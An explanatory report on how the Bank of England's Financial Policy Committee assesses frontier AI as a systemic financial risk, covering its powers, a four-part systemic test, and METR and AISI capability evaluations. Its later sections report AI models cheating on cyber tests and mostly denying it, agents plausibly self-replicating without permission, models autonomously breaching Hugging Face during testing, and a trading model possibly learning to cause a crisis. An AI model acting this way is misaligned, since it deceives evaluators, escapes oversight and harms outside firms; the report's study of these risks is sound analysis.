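# How macroprudential committees assess frontier AI as a risk to financial stability

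## What a macroprudential committee is and what it can do

Macroprudential policy protects the financial system as a whole, rather than single firms. In the United Kingdom it is the job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies, monitors and acts on systemic risks. Systemic risk is the risk that disruption spreads until the financial system cannot provide services the economy depends on, such as payments, credit and insurance. For most of its existence, the FPC has focused on debt, mortgages and bank capital. By the summer of 2026 it was also treating artificial intelligence as a systemic concern. Progress in frontier AI over the previous six months had brought "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability", according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

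Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change every few months. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human input. For example, an agent looking for a flaw in a program can read the code, run a test, and try something else if the test fails. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

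### Why supervising each firm is not enough

The FPC was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the government had to bail out several banks. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, nobody had been overseeing the financial system as a whole, and supervising individual banks had not filled the gap. An interim committee began work in 2011, and the statutory one followed in April 2013. Two regulators, not the FPC, oversee individual firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct and markets.

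A separate committee makes sense because a risk can look small at every firm and still be large in total. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, give the example of funding chains. Each bank or fund in a chain borrows for a somewhat shorter time than it lends. The gap looks modest on its own books, but the whole chain turns very short-term money into long-term loans. Before 2008, lenders also packaged loans and sold them on, which spread the risk of default widely but gave the original lender less reason to check whether the borrower could repay. In both cases, a firm does not bear most of the costs that its failure would impose on others, so it tends to spend too little on preventing that failure.

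The same reasoning applies to operational resilience, the ability of firms and the system to keep vital services running through disruption, or to restore them in time. Bennett and colleagues call the resilience of individual firms the foundation, then list the risks it doesn't cover: firms depend on one another in complex ways that are hard to see, they buy services from a few suppliers, they share the same weaknesses, and the whole system relies on common data. Fifty banks could each have a sound recovery plan that relies on the same cloud provider, and a supervisor who examined them one at a time could pass them all. Most of the FPC's later argument about AI and cyber attacks builds on this point, which the Bank's staff set out in 2024, before the models that alarmed the committee in 2026.

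### Shock, financial vulnerability and resilience

A shock is an event that starts the trouble, such as a war, a jump in interest rates or a cyber attack. A financial vulnerability is a standing weakness, such as high leverage (heavy use of borrowed money), that makes a shock do more damage. Resilience is the ability to absorb the damage and keep providing services.

In 2026, a shock exposed a vulnerability in the market for gilts, which are UK government bonds. The shock was the conflict in the Middle East that began in late February, which drove up energy prices and bond yields around the world. The vulnerability was the leverage of hedge funds, which had bought gilts with borrowed money and pushed yields further than the news alone would have done as they cut their positions. The market still handled the volume of trading. The FPC attributed this partly to stronger money market funds and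 stronger liability-driven investment funds, which pension schemes use to match their assets to the pensions they will owe. In September 2022 the liability-driven funds had been the weak point, and the FPC had recommended that the Bank intervene because the gilt market had stopped working properly. The comparison is only a rough guide to how much the reforms achieved, because the FPC is judging its own policy and the two shocks were different in kind. It does show that the same part of the system can amplify one shock and help to absorb another.

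Bennett and colleagues note that a committee can seldom prevent a shock and cannot foresee them all, and conclude that the FPC should build resilience whatever the risk turns out to be. Authorities usually measure resilience against a severe but plausible scenario, which they expect firms and the system to withstand. The Bank tests large banks against such scenarios and has also run cyber stress tests. An operational disruption can be the shock itself, as when an attack stops payments while markets are calm. It can also worsen an existing shock, as when the same attack comes while markets are falling and firms urgently need to move cash.

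### Objectives and members

The *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, makes it the FPC's primary objective to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. Subject to that, the committee must support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Act does not authorise the FPC to do anything that, in the committee's opinion, would be likely to significantly harm the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth over the medium or long term.

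The Act defines a systemic risk as one that threatens the stability of the financial system "as a whole or of a significant part of that system", whether it arises in the UK or abroad. Its examples are connections between institutions, the way risk is distributed within the sector, and unsustainable leverage, debt or credit growth. Technology is not among them, but the list is open, so the FPC needed no new legislation to consider risks from AI, including from models built abroad.

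Each year the Chancellor of the Exchequer sends the committee recommendations about its remit, and the committee must reply, giving reasons for any it declines to follow. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), sent on 28 October, describes the purpose of stability as avoiding serious interruptions to the vital functions of finance: payment and settlement, channelling money from savers to borrowers, and insurance against risk. In the letter, the Chancellor welcomes the FPC's work on AI but also asks for regulation that is internationally competitive and does not unduly constrain investment, so the committee is under pressure to support these aims as well as stability.

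The FPC has thirteen members. Six are Bank officials: the Governor, who chairs it, four Deputy Governors, and the Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk. The others are the chief executive of the FCA, five external members appointed by the Chancellor, and a Treasury representative, who does not vote. The external members' backgrounds include finance, academia and policymaking abroad. One of the Deputy Governors runs the PRA, so the heads of both regulators help write the recommendations they receive. No seat is reserved for a specialist in computing, and the committee depends on staff briefings and outside evidence about the capabilities of AI models.

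The FPC's chair must seek consensus and call a vote only if that fails. According to Bennett and colleagues, the committee had never needed a vote up to September 2024. The FPC does publish disagreements, but without naming members. According to the June 2026 Record, "some" members feared that a proposed change to bank leverage rules would encourage more borrowing in markets. The Record's paragraphs on frontier AI mention no disagreement.

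### What the committee publishes

The Bank must publish a Record of each FPC meeting within six weeks. The Record must set out every decision, including any decision to do nothing, and summarise the deliberations behind it. The committee may withhold information if it thinks publishing it on time would be against the public interest, but it must then either consider a later date or keep the question under review. This exception could matter when the committee discusses cyber weaknesses, because a frank account might help an attacker.

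Twice a year the FPC also publishes a Financial Stability Report (FSR), a longer assessment of the system's strengths, weaknesses, risks and outlook. In it, the committee must report how far its own actions have met its objectives. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) has two sections on AI out of six, one on the money invested in it and the other on what frontier models can do. The committee also occasionally publishes a Financial Stability in Focus, a paper on a single subject. In the 2024 paper, it set out its approach to operational resilience and asked important firms to identify which of their services are vital to UK financial stability.

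### Powers, from the weakest to the strongest

The mildest thing the FPC can do is state a judgement in public. Before the UK left the European Union, the committee kept a running checklist of what the government and firms needed to have in place to avoid disruption to customers. Most of the items were for others to carry out, and the checklist drew attention to whatever was missing. The committee can also endorse what other authorities have said, as it did in June 2026 with a joint statement on frontier AI from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury. An endorsement shows firms that the committee responsible for the whole system agrees with the advice, but it creates no legal duty.

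Because warnings had not been enough before 2008, Parliament gave the FPC two formal powers. The first is to make Recommendations. The FPC can make one to the PRA or the FCA about any of their functions, as long as it does not single out a particular firm. If the Recommendation is made on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulator must act on it as soon as reasonably practicable, or tell the committee how far it has not done so and why. That explanation goes into the next Record. The FPC may also make Recommendations to anyone else, including the Treasury, but these recipients have no duty to comply or explain. It can therefore ask the Treasury to extend regulation to activities that have grown up outside it.

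The FPC's best-known Recommendation concerns mortgages. In June 2014 the committee asked the regulators to ensure that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more made up no more than 15% of any lender's new mortgages. The PRA responded with rules and the FCA with guidance. In June 2025 the committee changed the limit to apply to all lenders combined, so an individual lender may now exceed 15%. This fits the committee's macroprudential role, because its concern is the total amount of risky lending in the country, whichever bank does it. Between 2013 and September 2024 the committee made 24 Recommendations, on subjects including cyber resilience.

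A Direction is stronger, because the PRA or FCA must obey it, but it is also much narrower. The FPC can use it only for measures that the Treasury has prescribed by order and Parliament has approved. These cover banks' capital requirements for lending to particular sectors, their leverage ratio (capital measured against total exposures, without adjusting for risk) and limits on mortgage lending. The FPC cannot use a Direction to name a firm, set a deadline or require a regulator to act outside its powers, and it must review each Direction every twelve months. It has a Direction in force only on the leverage ratio.

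Every item on that list concerns capital or mortgages, so a Recommendation is the FPC's strongest formal instrument against a flaw in widely used software or the dependence of many banks on one AI supplier. The Treasury could add a new measure. In an emergency it could do so before Parliament votes, but the order would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

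The FPC sets one requirement itself every quarter, the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), which is an extra layer of capital that banks hold against their UK exposures. Capital here means funding, mainly from shareholders, that takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. The committee raises the buffer as financial vulnerabilities build up and cuts it when losses threaten lending. The rate applies to risk-weighted exposures, in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one of the same size.

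If a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, all in the UK, a 2% rate gives a buffer of £2 billion of capital. Suppose the bank's total requirement, including the buffer, is 13%, and it holds exactly £13 billion. It then loses £2 billion in a recession, leaving £11 billion. Without raising new capital, it would have to shrink its exposures to about £85 billion (11 ÷ 0.13) to get back to 13%, and households and businesses would find credit harder to get just when they needed it. If the FPC cuts the rate to zero, the requirement falls to 11% and the bank can carry on lending as before. The FPC made such a cut at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

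The FPC regards a buffer rate of around 2% as neutral, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026) reports that it kept the rate there on 19 November 2026. A week later, the FPC proposed lowering capital requirements for large banks overall by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets. The neutral buffer rate would stay at 2%, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

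The buffer offers limited protection against AI risks, because capital can cover the losses from a cyber attack but cannot get a payment system running again. For that kind of disruption, the FPC uses an impact tolerance, which is the time by which the financial system should be able to make payments again.

### Comparable bodies elsewhere

In the European Union, the European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations, while the European Central Bank can tighten some national capital measures for banks in the euro area. The ECB also publishes its own assessment twice a year, and the November 2026 edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) carried special features on AI adoption and on AI in cyber security. The United States has the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators under the Treasury Secretary. It can place an individual non-bank financial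 company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The FPC has no such power over individual firms. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board, currently chaired by the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, coordinates national authorities, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the bank capital standards from which the countercyclical buffer comes. Neither can legally bind a country. The International Monetary Fund monitors the global system and publishes its own financial stability report.

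## When a technology becomes a risk to the whole financial system

A bank whose app fails for a day has to answer to its customers and its supervisor. The failure concerns the FPC only if it threatens a vital service across the system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024), the FPC's paper on operational resilience, explains how one can lead to the other. The committee did not write its reasoning as a formal test, but it amounts to one with four premises:

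1. The technology can cause a disruption or make one worse.
2. The disruption hits many firms together, or hits a firm that others cannot replace.
3. Substitutes and recovery come too slowly.
4. A vital service fails as a result.

A technology threatens the whole financial system only if all four conditions hold, but it can seriously harm a single firm without meeting them all. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved to a new IT platform that failed immediately. The failure affected all its branches and many of its 5.2 million customers, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million, but the problems did not spread beyond TSB.

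### Causing or worsening disruption

Technology can matter to the FPC even when it does not start a crisis. The shock in September 2022 was financial. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than 1.2 percentage points in three days, and liability-driven funds suddenly needed cash. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a Bank staff paper, describes how slow administration made the shock worse. Some custody banks, which look after the funds' assets, could not keep up with requests, and delays in topping up the funds' cash added to the pressure to sell gilts in a falling market. Custody banks with automated processes coped relatively well, so more automation would have helped in this case.

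The main worry about frontier AI is cyber attacks, though one can fairly object that the models are not yet good enough at them. UK Finance, the banking trade body, makes this point in its summary of the FPC's July 2026 findings. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, had found that the latest ones could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human input, but its tests had not shown that they could reliably break into well-defended targets. Defenders can also use the same models.

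The worst predictions call for caution, but frontier AI could disrupt financial firms even if those predictions are wrong. An attacker can target a small supplier instead of a large bank. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury judged the models' cyber capabilities to be "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at lower cost. AI could also cause disruption without an attack. If it finds software vulnerabilities faster, firms have to install fixes faster, and a badly tested fix can take systems down by itself. It is harder to say how many firms would have outages at the same time, and for how long.

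### Hitting many firms at once

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on any given day. In the first case, each bank runs its own systems and the outages are independent. In the second, all ten use the same provider, and every outage starts with that provider.

| On any given day | Separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% |
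| Chance that at least three are down | 0.011% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

If ten banks use separate systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01 to the tenth power, so it practically never happens. Three banks would fail on the same day only about once in 24 years. If all ten rely on a shared provider with the same 1% risk, they fail together three or four days a year. Each bank's own risk and the expected number of failures are the same in both cases.

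Partial dependence on a shared provider is still dangerous. If the provider causes half of each bank's outages, all ten banks go down together on at least 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year.

The failure rate assumed for the shared provider may be too high, because a big cloud company may be far more reliable than anything a medium-sized bank could build. The FPC accepts that outside suppliers can make some firms more resilient. If the shared provider fails on only 0.1% of days, the expected number of banks down on a given day falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and every bank is individually better off. But all ten now fail together about once every three years, which almost never happened when they had separate systems.

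On these figures, the shared provider does more harm overall only if one joint outage is worse than a hundred single ones. That threshold is high but not absurd for payments. When one bank is down, its customers may have a card from another bank and its counterparties can borrow elsewhere for the afternoon, but those options mostly disappear when ten are down. An FPC member argued in a Bank of England speech in May 2026 that features of the system can make the impact of a shock "greater than the sum of their initial firm-level impacts". This is the usual macroprudential argument, and it is plausible, but nobody has measured how much greater the impact is, so the size of the multiple is a judgement.

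Common software can have the same effect as a common provider. In the SolarWinds hack of 2020, attackers exploited a weakness in software that many organisations used. A disruption can also be systemic if it hits an institution that can't readily be replaced, such as a central payment system or a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. A group of small firms can matter as much as a large one if they all fail for the same reason, or if people think they might.

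### Recovering too slowly

Under the FPC's impact tolerance, critical payments should be completed by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible scenario. Two outages have come close to testing this. On 14 August 2023 a technical fault stopped the Bank's settlement system for six hours. The system handles over £700 billion on an average day. On 18 July 2024 CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system, stopped settling payments for four hours because of a fault at Swift, the messaging network it relied on. In both cases, every payment still went through the same day.

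Substitutes can also limit the damage. In November 2023 criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, to attack ICBC Financial Services, an American broker-dealer that clears trades in US government bonds. The attack disrupted the market somewhat, but traders had several other ways to deal, and the wider effects were small.

These cases show real resilience, as the FPC says, but it is harder to recover from corrupted data than from a system that has stopped working. After the Bank's 2022 cyber stress test, in which participants had to deal with corrupted data in retail payments, the FPC accepted that rushing to meet the end-of-day deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. Several firms may also plan to fall back on the same spare capacity, which may be too small for all of them at once, even though each firm's plan can look sensible on its own.

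Alternatives cost money, and keeping them ready can make everyday services less efficient. Adeney and colleagues therefore want the balance judged case by case. A firm using an AI service would need to know how quickly it could switch to another model without breaking the systems it had built around the first. A contract with a second supplier is of little use if switching takes months and the firm has payments to make the same day.

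### How an outage spreads to a vital service

Vital services have often continued through large outages. In 2012 an IT failure at RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank affected at least 6.5 million customers, and in June 2018 a partial failure at Visa Europe stopped 5.2 million transactions from going through properly. Neither caused a financial crisis. An outage causes systemic harm only if the damage spreads, and the FPC's 2024 paper describes three ways this can happen.

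Operational contagion occurs when a disruption at one firm stops others from doing their own work. If a bank cannot send payments, the firms expecting them cannot settle their own transactions. A firm's defensive measures can also spread disruption. In the ICBC attack, the firm disconnected from BNY Mellon, a large American bank, and so lost access to the electronic platform for settling US government bonds. Disconnecting was reasonable for ICBC, and the attack did not reach other firms, but ICBC's clients had to reroute their trades and a backlog built up.

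Financial contagion spreads through cash shortages and losses. Banks use the payments coming in during the day to fund those going out, so when one bank stops sending payments, another can run short. Adeney and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kotidis and Schreft of a cyber attack on a US technology supplier, which made it hard for several banks to send payments over Fedwire, the American high-value payment system. Other banks received less than they expected and had to draw on their reserves or borrow from the Federal Reserve or one another. This stopped the problem from spreading further because they had reserves and could still borrow. A firm that misses a margin call, a demand for collateral against its trades, can even be put into default when it has the money to pay.

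One bank's failure can also spread through loss of confidence. Customers may withdraw money from a healthy bank because they think it uses the same software as the one that failed, and lenders may be reluctant to lend to it for the same reason. The FPC considers loss of confidence the most likely way for an operational incident to cause financial instability. Staff can process payments by hand if a system fails, but restoring trust is much harder. Cyber attacks are especially damaging to confidence because for a time nobody may know who is responsible, whether the attack is over, or which records are still correct.

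Each of the three can set off another. For example, an outage could cause a cash shortage, and news of the shortage could start a run. The FPC uses this to explain why outages could threaten the financial system even though earlier ones caused no wider harm. The explanation is reasonable, but the committee has the least direct evidence for the route it considers most likely.

### CrowdStrike and the crisis that has not happened

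In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cyber security company, distributed a flawed update that disrupted about 8.5 million Windows computers. It caused problems for businesses around the world, including UK high street banks and other financial firms. The incident did not involve AI, but it is a good case for trying the test because the fault was in a product that firms had bought to make themselves safer.

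The CrowdStrike update disrupted many firms at once and took down some important banking and payment services for a time. Adeney and colleagues judge that it "did not risk affecting financial stability" because it was resolved quickly. On the four premises, it was not systemic because the outage, though large and shared, ended too soon to bring down a vital service. There was also no evidence of malice, so people had less reason to fear that worse was coming. An attacker could have chosen a bad day in the markets and left firms unsure whether their systems were clean. Such an attack might have been systemic, but we can't learn how likely it is from an accident that firms fixed quickly.

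A broader objection is that no cyber incident has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. The FPC acknowledged in March 2024 that no operational incident in the UK financial sector had led to financial instability. After years of warnings, this record should count as some evidence that the risk is overstated, since attackers have had plenty of motive.

The absence of a systemic cyber crisis so far is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, because rare events leave little data. Suppose the chance of such a crisis were the same every year, and twenty years had passed without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would be compatible with an annual chance anywhere from close to zero to about 14%. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, which the FPC doubts as finance becomes more digital and attackers get better tools.

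A weakness of the committee's position is that almost any incident can seem to support it. The committee can cite serious damage as evidence of the danger, or say that a harmless incident could have been worse. Thresholds set in advance help with this problem. One example is the UK's deadline for critical payments, which both settlement outages stayed within. The European Systemic Risk Board has been working on a more general threshold, a "systemic impact tolerance objective", which would define the point at which a cyber incident might need a macroprudential response. It was piloting the approach when Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience* appeared.

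### Four ways in which AI could pass the test

The FPC applied this thinking to AI in April 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out four channels of risk: core decisions at banks and insurers, financial markets, AI service providers, and external cyber threats. In the first quarter of 2026, the committee looked at these channels again and asked how large each risk was, how it was changing, and whether there was enough data to monitor it.

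The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) used "advanced AI" to mean complex deep learning, generative models and AI agents. It expected the risks to grow, potentially fast, because more firms intended to use these systems. The record is more specific about some channels of risk than others.

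When banks use AI in core decisions such as lending, many of them could make the same mistake. If many lenders built their credit models from the same open-source component, and it contained an unnoticed error, they would all underestimate the risk of lending to the same kind of borrower. When the loans went bad, several large banks would take losses together and cut back on new lending. The FPC compares this with the years before 2008, when lenders collectively mispriced risk without AI. Better models could also help lenders judge risk more accurately and lend to sound small businesses that now struggle to get credit.

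In March 2026 the FPC found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for credit or insurance underwriting. Firms thought the systems were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk. The finding doesn't cover older methods, which can also lead different firms to make the same error. Insurers already made wide use of AI-based models in pricing and underwriting in 2025, and some banks used established techniques such as decision trees in lending.

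AI could lead traders in financial markets to hold the same positions and sell them at the same time. For example, several funds might use similar models trained on similar data, and buy the same bonds with borrowed money. If a fall in price then forces one fund to sell, its sales lower the price further and force the others to sell too. The FPC also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to cause one. But AI could also make simultaneous selling less likely, by helping funds manage their risks or offer clients more varied portfolios.

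In March, the committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. But it was concerned about future use and asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on AI agents in markets and payments, because a firm could profit from an agent while others suffered from extra fraud or sharper price moves. By November it was examining how agents at different firms might react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

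AI suppliers can become a risk to the whole financial system if many firms rely on the same few. Most firms cannot afford to build a large language model, so they rent one, often through a cloud provider. If they came to depend on the same few models for serving customers, an outage could leave many of them unable to make urgent payments. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the FCA, found that 75% of firms were already using AI and that a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary, the three most commonly named providers made up 73% of reported cloud providers and 44% of reported model providers. These shares show that firms often name the same suppliers, but not how much would stop if one of them failed, since the survey counts a model that drafts meeting notes as a use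 just as it counts one that handles payments. The 2024 figures are no longer the latest, because the Bank and the FCA ran the survey again for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

The March Record draws no separate conclusion about providers, but its general finding suggests that the risk was still limited, because few firms had put advanced AI into their most important work. The committee sounded more worried in November. In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), it cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how one provider can disrupt many firms at once, and warned that AI adoption was deepening such dependencies and creating new ones.

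Outside attackers can use AI against banks whether or not the banks use it themselves. A criminal group might use a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, or to write convincing messages that trick staff into giving away access. Banks' own AI can add to the danger. If several large banks deploy the same model and it has a security flaw, one method of attack may work against them all. AI also helps banks detect intrusions, and in 2025 the FPC described the overall effect on financial stability as uncertain.

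The March Record has no separate verdict on this channel either. Its general finding is much less reassuring here, because it was mostly about how far financial firms had adopted advanced AI, and a bank that has adopted none can still be attacked with it. In April the Governor said he saw major cyber security risks from Mythos, a new model from the American developer Anthropic. The FPC's judgement in June was graver, which the Bank of England's July report explains mainly by what the new models could do. The committee could not have learned that from a survey of banks.

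## What tests of AI models can tell a financial stability committee

The FPC does not test AI models. When it judged in June 2026 that progress in frontier AI had made the financial system riskier, it drew largely on the work of two outside organisations. One is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an independent research group that measures how much technical work AI agents can do by themselves. The other is AISI, which began in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

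Economists and regulators can't check a hacking test the way they would check a forecast of house prices, but they can ask whether different testers agree, what conditions the testers set, and how much of a result would carry over to a bank. The tests measure only whether a model can complete an attack under test conditions. The committee still has to judge how much harm criminals could do to real firms, and whether that harm could cause a vital service to fail.

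### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

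METR gets the human times by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. There are over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. An agent attempts each one six times. METR then fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against task length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

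The Bank of England's July 2026 Financial Stability Report used figures on the length of tasks that frontier models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. This time horizon rose from a few seconds in 2020 to several hours in 2025. METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months. The latest models had reached 16 hours at a 50% success rate, more than earlier trends had predicted.

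The two doubling times cover different periods, so both can be correct. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it combined the new measurements with its old ones for the earliest models, and found that the horizon had still doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019. The four-month figure covers only the recent part of that period, when progress has been faster. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, compared with eightfold when it doubles every four months.

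The 16-hour figure needs more caution because it is about the most that METR can measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a much better model might not get a clearly higher score. The long tasks are also the least certain part of the data. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR does not publish a horizon for every important model, though it still assesses new ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report among the contents of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model.

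A bank would not use a tool that fails half the time, but an attacker might, if failed attempts did the attacker little harm. The length of task a model can handle also depends heavily on the success rate required. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 90% of the time on tasks of just under two hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

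An attacker can also retry after failing. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. METR's results suggest that retrying helps less than this. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where retrying would have helped.

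### AISI's cyber tests

METR's tasks cover technical work in general, while AISI tests hacking specifically. In July 2026, AISI described two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each test one cyber skill at one of four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out every step of an attack.

For the narrow tasks, AISI calculates a time horizon much as METR does, but at 80% reliability. It also limits how much work a model can do on a task by capping it at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this estimate was shortened to 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than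 either trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. The stricter success rate does not seem to have affected the measured pace much. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, got a similar result in separate tests involving ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models the firm tested succeeded half the time at tasks of about three hours.

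This agreement is useful to a committee that can't run the tests itself, but the estimates are less independent than they look, because all three groups use METR's method. That method may overstate how long tasks take people. METR thinks its own times are probably too long, because the people it times know less about each task than someone who does the same work in their job. If every time were twice what it should be, the true horizons would be half as long, but the doubling times would not change. The estimated pace of progress is therefore more reliable than the number of hours, unless the errors are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. They could be, because many of METR's longest times are estimated rather than measured.

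The July FSR also describes a reverse-engineering challenge in which the model had to work out how a program functioned. GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert, so it was about 70 times faster. One task is weak evidence of a model's general ability, but the result shows why a time horizon can mislead a reader who takes it for the time an attack would last, since a model may finish a "12-hour task" in minutes.

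The cyber ranges are closer to a real attack than short puzzles are. By July, recent models had completed both of AISI's harder ranges, which simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. No earlier model had completed either. Mythos Preview was the first to finish one of them, The Last Ones, in April. The result mattered to the FPC because an attacker has to string many steps together and recover from mistakes, and a model that can only solve short puzzles needs a skilled person to do that.

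AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models could do for someone who had got round the safeguards, not for an ordinary customer.

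Zero Energy answers a reasonable objection to the earlier ranges, that the models had only found routes the designers had left for them. It also suggests that a test can go from impossible to easy within one or two model generations, and a committee that meets quarterly could miss the change.

### From a test network to a bank

The FPC's July report points out that AISI's tests had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that look for an intruder and respond. A model in such a test can try one thing after another without hiding its activity. In a bank, the first clumsy attempt might alert the security team, which could then close the account the attacker was using. The FPC did not claim that frontier models could already break into a well-defended bank. The report also cites METR's finding in May that AI agents inside leading developers could plausibly start running copies of themselves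 without permission, but could not do it robustly. METR was not testing attacks on companies, but the FPC took the finding as a sign that models still struggled to work reliably and covertly outside a test.

The stronger controls in Zero Energy narrow this gap but don't close it, because they don't replace a person who notices something odd and changes the plan.

In July, after the FPC's June meeting, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they did so autonomously. Because the models breached a real company's systems, the incident provides evidence that a simulation can't. But it is a single incident at a technology company, so a committee can't use it to estimate how often a similar attack on a bank would succeed.

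Banks differ from test networks in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Their networks are much larger than those in The Last Ones, and an intruder would have to find the systems that matter and get past separate checks on payments and records. But large banks also have old technology, complicated procedures for changing it, and many outside suppliers, all of which the FPC expects to slow repairs even when a bank knows about a flaw. Test scores don't show the net effect of these differences. Measuring it would require a test on a copy of a bank's own network, with the bank's own defenders at work.

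A successful break-in is not necessarily systemic. Whether the damage stops a vital service depends on how the financial system is built, which the AISI tests don't measure. The FPC is also concerned that models could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities, and that repairing them could strain banks even without a break-in.

Test scores can also understate what models can do at their best, and AISI has noted several reasons why its own evaluations may do so. The token limit is a likely reason, because a well-funded attacker could let a model work for longer than AISI did. Testers may also fail to find the tools and instructions that suit a new model, while criminals with months to experiment might find them.

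Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. If a model gets the answer by a shortcut that testers miss, they credit it with a skill it has not shown. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. METR uses software and human reviewers to find suspicious runs and corrects the scores. AISI built an automated monitor but treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

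On balance, a success on a cyber range is better evidence than a failure. If AISI has ruled out cheating, a success proves the model can carry out that attack under those conditions. A failure might mean the model lacks the skill, or that it had too few tokens or the wrong tools. So the FPC was right to warn that "firms and authorities should not assume those limits will persist". It reasoned that the missing skills were closely related to those that had just improved. Five months later, Zero Energy confirmed this, at least for networks with better controls.

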